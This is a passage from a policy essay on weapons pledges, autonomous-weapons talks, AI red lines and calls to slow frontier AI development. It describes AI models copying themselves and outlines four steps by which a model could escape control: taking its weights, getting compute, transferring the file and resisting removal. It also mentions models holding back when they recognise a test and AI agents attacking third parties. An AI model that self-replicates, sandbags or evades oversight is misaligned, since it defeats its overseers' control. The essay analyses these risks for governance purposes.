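The AI Act also classes robots that read emotions from faces or voices as high-risk. They will have to be designed for effective human oversight once the high-risk duties apply, which they do not yet. The Machinery Regulation adds safety tests. Perlo and colleagues find that the overlap between the two laws produces confusing requirements, and that existing rules are poorly suited to robots that keep learning.

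The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a manufacturer that deceives customers, and a company that sells a robot as a treatment for dementia is subject to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. Some states go further. New York requires providers of AI companions to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human, and California requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake the AI for a human. Legislators wrote both laws for chatbots, but the wording appears broad enough to cover a talking robot. Neither law prevents a company from designing a robot to strengthen an adult's attachment to it.

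Sweatman (2026) reports in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that some American states subsidise companion robots for older people through public health programmes. Those states could also influence the products by making the money conditional on an exit plan or on rules for the recordings. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to a robot's data after its owner dies. China's proposed standard would require irreversible deletion when a robot is scrapped, which would protect the man's secrets from the next owner. It would also destroy his stories about Ingrid if nobody had asked him, while he could still decide, whether his daughter could keep them.

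## Bans on particular uses: weapons pledges and red lines

A ban on a particular use avoids much of the difficulty of writing rules for machines that keep improving. A general code has to say how much testing or supervision is enough, which nobody can judge without knowing what the system can do. For example, whether a robot may wash a confused man without a nurse within earshot depends on how well it recognises fear, so the rule has to change as robots improve. A ban such as "No machine may choose which person to kill" applied to a crude quadcopter in 2015 and will apply to any humanoid in 2035, and nobody has to predict how capable that humanoid will be.

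A ban can also attract people who agree on little else. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety argued that countries unable to settle what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). But a ban gives no guidance on anything it permits. A prohibition on killing doesn't help a daughter decide whether the robot may stop her father on the stairs. Drafters must also describe the forbidden act precisely, and governments have been discussing how to do that for weapons for more than a decade.

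### Letters from researchers and founders

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing them. Once activated, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, so the operator may not know what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person decides what it strikes, and when and where, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

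In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published the first large appeal against autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which more than 34,000 people eventually signed. Its argument is mostly about cost. Autonomous weapons do not require the expensive, hard-to-get materials that nuclear weapons do. The researchers expected that if one major power built them, the others would follow, and mass production would make them cheap. Terrorists and warlords would then get them through the black market. The researchers concluded that governments should prevent the arms race from starting.

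Part of this forecast has held up. Autonomous weapons have become cheaper and more sophisticated, and armies are using more of them. Their spread to terrorists is less certain, and in November 2026 the UN human rights office still described it as a possibility.

The researchers' letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excludes defensive systems, such as ship guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. "Meaningful" is harder to apply. Suppose a drone system proposes targets and an officer approves 200 of them in an hour. He has an average of 18 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank but not to find out who is in a parked car. The letter does not specify whether this counts as meaningful control, but a treaty would have to.

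Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). They implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not contain the word "ban", though IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* presented it as a demand for one. The convention is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members had just set up an expert group on autonomous weapons, then cancelled the first meeting because a few states had not paid their dues.

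The signatories included Elon Musk, two founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Chow of UBTECH, which now sells humanoid companion robots. They said they felt especially responsible because others might turn their technology into weapons, but they made no promises about their own products.

In July 2018, over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. They meant it as a stopgap. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* first asks governments for laws against these weapons and, "these currently being absent", commits the signatories to a standard of their own. DeepMind's founders also signed the pledge. Their parent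 company, Google, made a separate promise about weapons that year and has since withdrawn it.

### What six robot makers promised

In October 2022, after about a year of discussion, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter. A video from that summer had shown a robot dog, apparently a Unitree model, firing a submachine gun strapped to its back. The companies' central promise, as quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), was that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes them work, and "we will not support others to do so".

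The companies reasoned that because their robots are widely available and can reach places where people live and work, arming them "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues" (Fortune, 2022). They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible and to explore technical features that would make misuse harder. They called on policymakers to prohibit misuse and on the rest of the industry to make similar pledges.

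They left a good deal out:

- **Purpose-built weapons.** The promise covers only general-purpose robots and the companies' robotics software.
- **Unarmed military work.** A signatory can sell an army a robot that scouts a building or carries ammunition.
- **Existing state weapons.** The companies said they took no issue with technologies that governments already used for defence and law enforcement.
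- **Enforcement.** They did not name an inspector or a penalty, and did not commit to disabling a robot after a customer arms it.

The pledge's most important omission in practice is unarmed work, because a robot that scouts for a rifle team helps kill people without carrying a weapon. But a ban on every military use would also stop robots from clearing mines or retrieving wounded soldiers. The companies drew the line at attached weapons, which can at least be seen in a photograph.

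The 2018 pledge is about who decides to kill, while the 2022 pledge is about what carries the weapon. They are easy to confuse because the press describes both as promises about killer robots.

| What a signatory might do | 2018 pledge | 2022 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a rifle to its robot dog, with a soldier aiming and firing by remote control | Complies | Breaks it |
| Build a special-purpose attack drone that picks its own human targets | Breaks it | Complies |
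| Fit a rifle to its humanoid and let the software pick human targets | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Sell an army a humanoid that carries ammunition | Probably complies | Complies |

A company that signed only one of them could therefore build a weapon that most people would expect it to have renounced.

### Business for companies that did not sign

Foundation, a San Francisco start-up founded after the six companies wrote their letter, has offered its humanoid robot, the Phantom, to the US military and openly wants it to carry weapons. According to Michigan Tech, a Chinese company was showing a robot dog with a machine gun on its back within two months of the letter, and a drone could drop the robot into place. Critics of voluntary pledges conclude that a promise by six firms does not reduce the number of armed robots, because the orders go to other companies instead.

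The effect of a weapons pledge depends on how well firms that have not signed can match those that have. Suppose an army has $50 million to spend on armed robot dogs. If a signatory would have charged $50,000 for each, the army could have bought 1,000. If a less experienced firm charges $80,000, the army gets 625, which are probably less stable, and the pledge has kept 375 armed robots out of service for the time being. If the other firm can match the signatory's price and quality, the pledge has kept out none. Either way, revenue from the order will help that firm improve, so the pledge's effect is likely to be largest at the start and to shrink as the technology spreads.

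The signatories' simplest reply is that a person can refuse to build a weapon without believing that the refusal will stop it from being built, just as many people would refuse to work as an executioner even in a state with plenty of other applicants. This is a good reason to sign a pledge, but it does not show that the pledge makes anyone safer.

Signatories also have a commercial reason to keep their promise, even when competitors profit from ignoring it. The 2015 researchers feared that AI weapons would cause a public backlash against their whole field, and a company that hopes to put robots in homes has more to lose than Foundation does from a video of its product firing a gun. But this reason lasts only as long as civilian sales are worth more to the signatories than military ones.

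Pledges may also put pressure on firms that have not made them. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in 2025. OpenAI signed an agreement with the department within days, as the critics would have predicted, but it said its contract contained similar limits. Outsiders cannot tell how similar they are in practice. Even so, the episode suggests that a refusal can have some effect without stopping the work.

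If anything, the critics' argument supports legislation. A national law against arming general-purpose robots would bind Foundation as well as Boston Dynamics, which would remove the advantage of not signing the pledge. The six companies also couldn't fully guarantee some of what they promised, because a company can't withhold its robots from a government that has the legal power to requisition them. With a national law, states would face a similar problem, since a state that gives up a weapon has to worry about states that don't.

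### The case for arming robots

Supporters of armed robots often argue that using them is a moral duty. Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former US Marine, argues that a country able to send machines into battle should not send soldiers instead. By this reasoning, a machine should be the first to enter a building that may contain a gunman, because nobody will mourn its loss. Police have already acted on this reasoning. In Dallas in 2016, after a gunman had killed five officers, police used a remotely controlled robot carrying an explosive charge to kill him without risking another officer.

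Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that robots might also be safer for civilians. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a family car because waiting another two seconds could get him killed. A robot can wait, since losing it costs only money, and it does not take revenge for a dead friend. In the UN talks, US diplomats have similarly stressed that better targeting could spare civilians.

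The military argument for autonomous weapons is that an enemy can defeat remotely piloted drones by jamming their radio links. An army that is under attack and short of soldiers may therefore see autonomy as the only way to keep its drones flying. Supporters add that their adversaries are building these weapons anyway.

These arguments support different weapons. LeBlanc's case for sparing soldiers applies just as well to a robot that a human operates from a safe distance, like the one in Dallas, and the 2018 pledge allows such robots. Arkin's case depends on the machine telling a family from a car full of fighters more reliably than a soldier can, and the laws of war also require judgements about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The models that Google DeepMind tested in 2025 were noticeably worse at recognising danger on video than in writing. A military system may do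 better, but its makers would have to prove it with tests that resemble a real checkpoint. Only the argument from jamming requires the weapon to choose its own targets, and that argument is a serious one for a country like Ukraine.

Opponents answer that a war is easier to start when one side risks only machines. The heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned in October 2023, in their first joint appeal on the subject, that an impression of lower risk could make governments more willing to fight (UN News, 2023). The 2015 letter acknowledged that robots might reduce casualties for their owner but raised the same concern. Nobody can yet say which effect is larger, but a government at war will tend to give more weight to the soldiers it saves now than to the wars it may make more likely years later.

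### What governments have agreed

The companies' letters all ask governments to act, and governments had three chances to do so in 2026. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined to sign. Their refusal was a bad sign for any treaty banning such weapons, since the declaration would not have prohibited any.

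In August António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeated their appeal for limits on autonomous weapons. They wrote that the world was now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. The two organisations want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as opposed to incoming missiles, and those whose effects an operator cannot predict. They would restrict other autonomous weapons without banning them.

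Some experts replied that armies had already crossed the line. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians sheltering in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that weapons of this type had no antenna for a human pilot but had a powerful computer with pretrained target categories. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies automated war, dates the crossing to a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which fully autonomous drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

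The evidence for both cases is thin. The account of the Ukrainian test comes from one official, and UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapons controls* calls the reports of fully autonomous drones in battle unconfirmed. In the July attack, people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software probably chose the final target there. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could have called off the attack in its last moments. It does not show whether the software was looking for people, a vehicle or a building, and under the UN's wording, whether the drone crossed the line depends on which of these it was looking for.

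More importantly, Jenkins told the newspaper that campaigners were racing to ban these weapons before armies found them useful, and "have basically lost that race". History only partly supports his view, since states have given up weapons that their armies found useful. Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and most of the world later banned it and destroyed over 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. In 1997 many countries renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, though their soldiers had relied on them for decades. However, the largest military powers never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear Russia, which suggests that states are less confident about giving up a useful weapon when a neighbour keeps it.

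The third occasion was the review conference of the 1980 convention, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Before the conference, the expert group had agreed on elements for an instrument, though not on whether it would be binding, and in October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

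Around 100 countries supported binding rules at the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The talks ended with a mandate to work on an instrument for two more years and then recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference's president said that the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

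Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nakamitsu has a point, because in more than ten years of discussion the members had never before agreed to draft anything. But Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and governments have given themselves until late 2028 to draft an instrument that may not be binding.

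Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, as opponents of landmines did. Such a treaty could come sooner and would probably be stricter. It would not bind Russia, whose drone set off the argument in August, or the United States, Foundation's intended customer. It could still affect both countries if companies in the treaty states stopped supplying parts.

Until there is a dedicated ban, existing law still requires commanders who use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions, as with any other weapon. A ban would add a rule that applies before the attack, so a prosecutor would not have to work out what a commander could have known about software that nobody fully understands.

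### Red lines for AI in general

The most ambitious attempt to extend this approach beyond weapons is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. By July 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed it. The list also includes more than 90 organisations, among them Z.ai, a Chinese developer of frontier models.

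Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed specific red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its overseers about such abilities. They also ruled out systems that seek undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have crossed the line on cyberattacks, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

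The organisers of the 2025 call gave examples but did not endorse any particular list. They divided the examples into uses (what people do with AI) and behaviours (what the system itself can do).

| Example | The organisers' category | What an inspector would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Control of nuclear weapons | Use | Whether a person makes the decision to launch |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Whether a person had meaningful control of the attack |
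| Impersonating a human | Use | Whether users learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | How much the model adds to what a person could do without it |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Whether the model can copy itself without permission |
| Termination | Behaviour | Whether somebody can shut the system down at once |

The division matters because only bans on uses need little knowledge of future capability. A general who hands a launch decision to a computer breaks such a ban whether the computer is good or bad at the job. Lines on behaviour, such as a ban on models that help to make biological weapons, bring back much of the difficulty of judging capability, because testers have to measure how much each new model helps and revise the measurement as models and ordinary search tools improve.

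The organisers wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines and to have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A line is clear if two people who apply it to the same case reach the same answer, and verifiable if an outsider can discover that somebody has crossed it. A ban can be clear without being verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the organisers cite as a precedent, is fairly clear, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The later Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who oversaw the destruction of the declared stocks.

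For AI, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. Inspectors would find AI harder to track than uranium, which is scarce and radioactive, because somebody can copy an AI system's files onto a portable drive.

The campaign says it has held six workshops in five countries and engaged diplomats from more than twenty. Participants at every workshop independently named the same six dangers, among them loss of control, offensive hacking and autonomous weapons. This is some evidence of agreement, though people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are not a random sample. The organisers hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and that by December either a General Assembly resolution or a group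 of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. Their summary of progress includes a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by the summit, and in early December 2026 there was no sign of a general agreement.

They also point to existing red lines. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and some of the governments that adopted it run very large surveillance systems. The 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that humans should control nuclear weapons is more encouraging, because neither side gains from an accidental launch. Agreement is much harder when a red line would require a state to give up an advantage it expects to use, as the Geneva talks showed.

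### Checking two of the lines

The red line on impersonation would forbid AI systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human. An inspector can test a publicly available service from the outside by opening ordinary accounts, holding conversations of different lengths and sincerely asking in each whether she is speaking to a person. If the system gives a false answer in 1% of conversations, 300 conversations have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it does so once in a thousand conversations, the same chance requires about 3,000, which software can easily carry out.

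A dishonest company could try to detect inspections and comply only during them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Inspectors could counter this by examining a sample of real conversations, with names removed. The wording would also need work. A man who knowingly asks for his late wife's voice is not deceived, at least at first, and customers who receive model-written replies from an employee are, in a sense, dealing with a human. Inspectors could agree on most cases if the rule ignored what users believe and instead required a notice at the start and a truthful answer to anyone who sincerely asks.

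This works for companies that offer a service under their own name. It does little about a fraudster who uses a freely available model on his own computer to imitate a grandson's voice when he phones pensioners. Inspectors don't know where he is, and the victim often can't tell the voice from a real one. Police may catch him afterwards by tracing the money, as they would any other fraudster. Inspectors can therefore verify the red line at the firms most likely to respect it anyway. This is still worth doing because those firms serve most of the users.

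A ban on self-replication is more difficult, partly because the term is unclear. The campaign's example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials when given access to a computer that held their own files. On a literal reading, developers had crossed this line nine months before the campaign began. Yet the organisers cite a forecast in which the median expert did not expect AI to be able to replicate and spread on the internet until 2027.

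Both statements can be true, because copying a file to the next folder is much easier than surviving in the wild. To do that, a model would have to:

1. obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) from a protected server;
2. get access to another powerful computer, by paying for it or breaking in;
3. transfer the file without anybody stopping it, and start the copy;
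4. keep the copy running when people try to remove it.

A treaty would have to specify which of these steps cross the red line. If the first two are enough, the line may come too early to be useful, but if all four are required, a regulator might not learn that it had been crossed until the copies were already out of control.

The tests can also show that a model is able to complete the steps in an isolated laboratory, but they cannot rule that ability out. A model that fails may have lacked a tool that somebody will give it next month, or may have recognised the test and held back. A treaty inspector could therefore prove a violation but never fully certify compliance, which is the assurance a government that distrusted its rival would want.

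A rule about the developer's conduct would be easier to check. It could forbid developers to run a model with access to its own weights, and require alarms on any large transfer out of the building and a report of every attempt at copying. An inspector with access to the data centre could examine the permissions and try to smuggle out a dummy file the same size as the weights. Such a rule requires containment, so it is closer to ordinary security regulation than to a red line. Developers who publish their weights could not comply with it, since anyone can download the file, including a model with an internet connection. Z.ai, which signed the call, publishes the weights of its leading models.

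## Calls to slow or halt development until conditions are met

An alarm on large transfers of a model's weights does not limit how fast the developer can build the next model. Since 2023, scientists, company employees and one chief executive have made five prominent appeals for developers to wait before taking some further step with frontier models. All five concern AI software, not robots. The appeals would affect a company in quite different ways, though news reports tend to call each one a demand for a pause. Suppose a company plans to start training a model in January, test it in May and release it in June.

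| Form | What the company must do | When the duty ends | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | Put off training until July | On a set date | Letter of March 2023 |
| Conditional prohibition | Train as planned, unless the model could be superintelligent | When stated conditions hold | Statement of October 2025 |
| Coordinated slowdown | Train, but within limits that also bind its rivals | When the parties change the limits | Amodei's essay of September 2026; the employees' letter of July 2026 requests only the tools for it |
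| Containment requirement | Train as planned, but run the May tests on computers with no outside connection | For each model, when overseers are satisfied | Scientists' letter of October 2026 |

### Five appeals and their reception

The Future of Life Institute published the first appeal in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

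No laboratory agreed and no government imposed a moratorium, though a dozen members of the European Parliament responded by calling for a world summit on AI. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as compliance. Musk announced his own AI company four months after signing the letter. The letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

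The Future of Life Institute launched its second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It consists of one sentence and a short preamble. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. By one later count, there were 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 from another group's petition. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who advised opposing American presidents, alongside a retired admiral and an adviser to the Pope.

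The statement names no addressee, although only governments could enforce a prohibition. Its supporters describe it differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while another signatory, writing in Stuff, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. No government has adopted it. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban, which is stricter, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

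Two employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the statement's early signatories (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nine months later, in July 2026, almost 900 employees of those companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The summer's incidents probably explain part of the increase, but the employees also asked for much less. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work, but did not say when anyone should use those tools.

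On the first day, 1,134 people had signed the open letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi roughly estimates that the signatories made up 9.8% of the workforce at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

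Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, complained that the letter was too mild. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Zvi replied that the cautious wording allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. For the same reason, the signatures don't show how many of these employees would support a slowdown now.

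The US government has done little to meet the request. In September it agreed with China on a hotline for AI incidents. A month earlier, a plan for the industry to regulate itself collapsed after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president, according to Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for the slowdown itself. He addressed other AI companies and the governments of democratic countries, and set out three steps:

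1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sinha notes that this would need an exemption from competition law.
3. Governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sinha describes four levels of ambition with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

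Anthropic committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but none named a rate of progress he would accept. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a small concession, since the July break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

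Governments were less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The White House accord later that month did recommend steps similar to the first, but without enforcement. China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

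The most recent of the five appeals, the scientists' letter of 13 October 2026, would not slow training. According to Reuters, its signatories came from 34 countries. They asked organisations that develop or test models with strong hacking abilities to adopt strict containment at once, starting with an air gap, a complete separation from outside networks. They asked governments for independent oversight and for an international body that would set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, to be made public eventually. The signatories accepted that ordinary security practice could have prevented some of the summer's breaches. LeCun reads the breaches in a similar way, so a person could support the letter without fearing superintelligence.

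Four days before the letter appeared, Virkkunen said the AI Act was enough. Two days before it appeared, the Trump administration lifted its block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. Early access lets one more team check models for dangers, but it does not create a common standard or a register.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build better ones still. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this without people, but may be able to soon.

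According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now keeps every new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to limit the speed of development by requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

If a model could build its successor in ten days, a company with no waiting period could go through about 36 generations of models in a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 15, and a 90-day wait to three or four. The wait makes less difference when a generation takes several months, as it does when people do much of the work, because staff can carry on with the older model in the meantime. The rule would therefore slow development mainly when the process became dangerously fast, much like a trigger rule.

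The rule's weak point is its definition of a new model. A company that improved the same model a little every day might never produce a new one under that definition. Congress would have to apply the limit to gains in capability, however the company achieved them.

### Whether control is falling behind

The appeals for a slowdown share an argument with three premises:

1. Companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to control it.
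2. With more time, researchers would close much of the gap.
3. Developers and governments can agree to slow down, and can check that the others do.

The October scientists' proposal requires less than this. A single company can isolate its tests immediately, whatever its rivals do, and without expecting a breakthrough in safety research.

Amodei bases the first premise on the speed of progress since the summer, which he attributes to AI's growing role in building AI, and on the break-in at Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a well-informed person's forecast, but the employees' letter shows that many people with access to unreleased models share the underlying concern.

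In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations were slow to adapt. They expect people to remain in control of AI without drastic policies, and warn that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient enough to absorb failures when they happen.

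Slow adoption does little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, which can happen before anyone has adopted the model. But the July break-in also supports the case for resilience. Fortune reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. Better defences at possible targets would help against runaway models, criminals and hostile states without requiring anyone to slow development. They may not be enough if attackers improve faster than thousands of ordinary companies can repair their systems.

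Virkkunen's related objection is that existing law already deals with the problem. The objection is reasonable, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the authorities. This overlaps with the register that the October scientists want, though the reports are not public. It is less clear how far these duties cover a model not yet on the European market, such as the unreleased one in the July break-in.

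David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser in 2025, argues that companies can slow down whenever they like and that liability already makes misaligned models expensive. Others add that customers will abandon agents that misbehave. Sinha replies that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, and customers' choices do not make companies account for damage to strangers. Those strangers can sue, but only after the damage is done, and they can recover only as much as the company can pay. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so that complying with a new law would not protect a company from a lawsuit. The legislators behind the leading state laws on frontier AI do not seem to think that those laws have settled the matter. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the summer's incidents "a warning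 shot to us all".

### What extra time would buy, and what it would cost

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so testing them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two spent aligning, testing and understanding models could greatly reduce the risk.

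His judgement of 2023 is too harsh in one respect. The signatories wanted protocols and outside audits, and institutions that can carry those out take years to build. Six months of work on those institutions in 2023 might have been useful in July 2026, even if it had taught nobody anything about deceptive models.

The second premise also depends on companies spending the time on safety. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, and says it is using the delay to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It promises to wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. An industry-wide slowdown without such conditions might only give companies more time to sell the models they have.

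Delay does harm too. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent five million deaths a year, a slowdown that postpones it by one year would lead to five million more deaths. But if uncontrolled AI might kill all eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers that chance by more than one in 1,600, or about 0.06 percentage points.

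The answer is different for Amodei's botnet than for extinction. A year's delay that cost the world $1 trillion in lost growth would be a bad way to prevent $300 billion of damage, even if the damage were otherwise certain. The case for a long halt therefore depends heavily on taking seriously the risk of extinction or something comparably irreversible. Sinha warns that this reasoning can justify any pause if the catastrophe is large enough, and that the people who want the pause are the ones who say how large it is. It would help if they estimated how much a particular delay would reduce the risk, which is harder than showing that the risk exists.

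Most of this objection does not apply to shorter and narrower measures. An air gap only makes testing somewhat less convenient, and supporters of the 2025 statement want to keep AI tools for medicine and energy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that society takes decades to absorb a new technology, delaying frontier development by some months would also postpone few cures, because hospitals would still be learning to use existing models.

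### Rivals who keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the third premise's main difficulty in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. But the situation may be more hopeful. Suppose two countries value the possible outcomes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

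| Own choice | If the other country slows down | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 1 |
| Race | 10 or 6 | 4 |

If racing alone is worth 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and no degree of trust makes it sensible to slow down. Suppose instead that it is worth only 6, because a country that races alone may also lose control of what it builds. Each country then prefers to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the other slows down, slowing down is better when

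8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.6.

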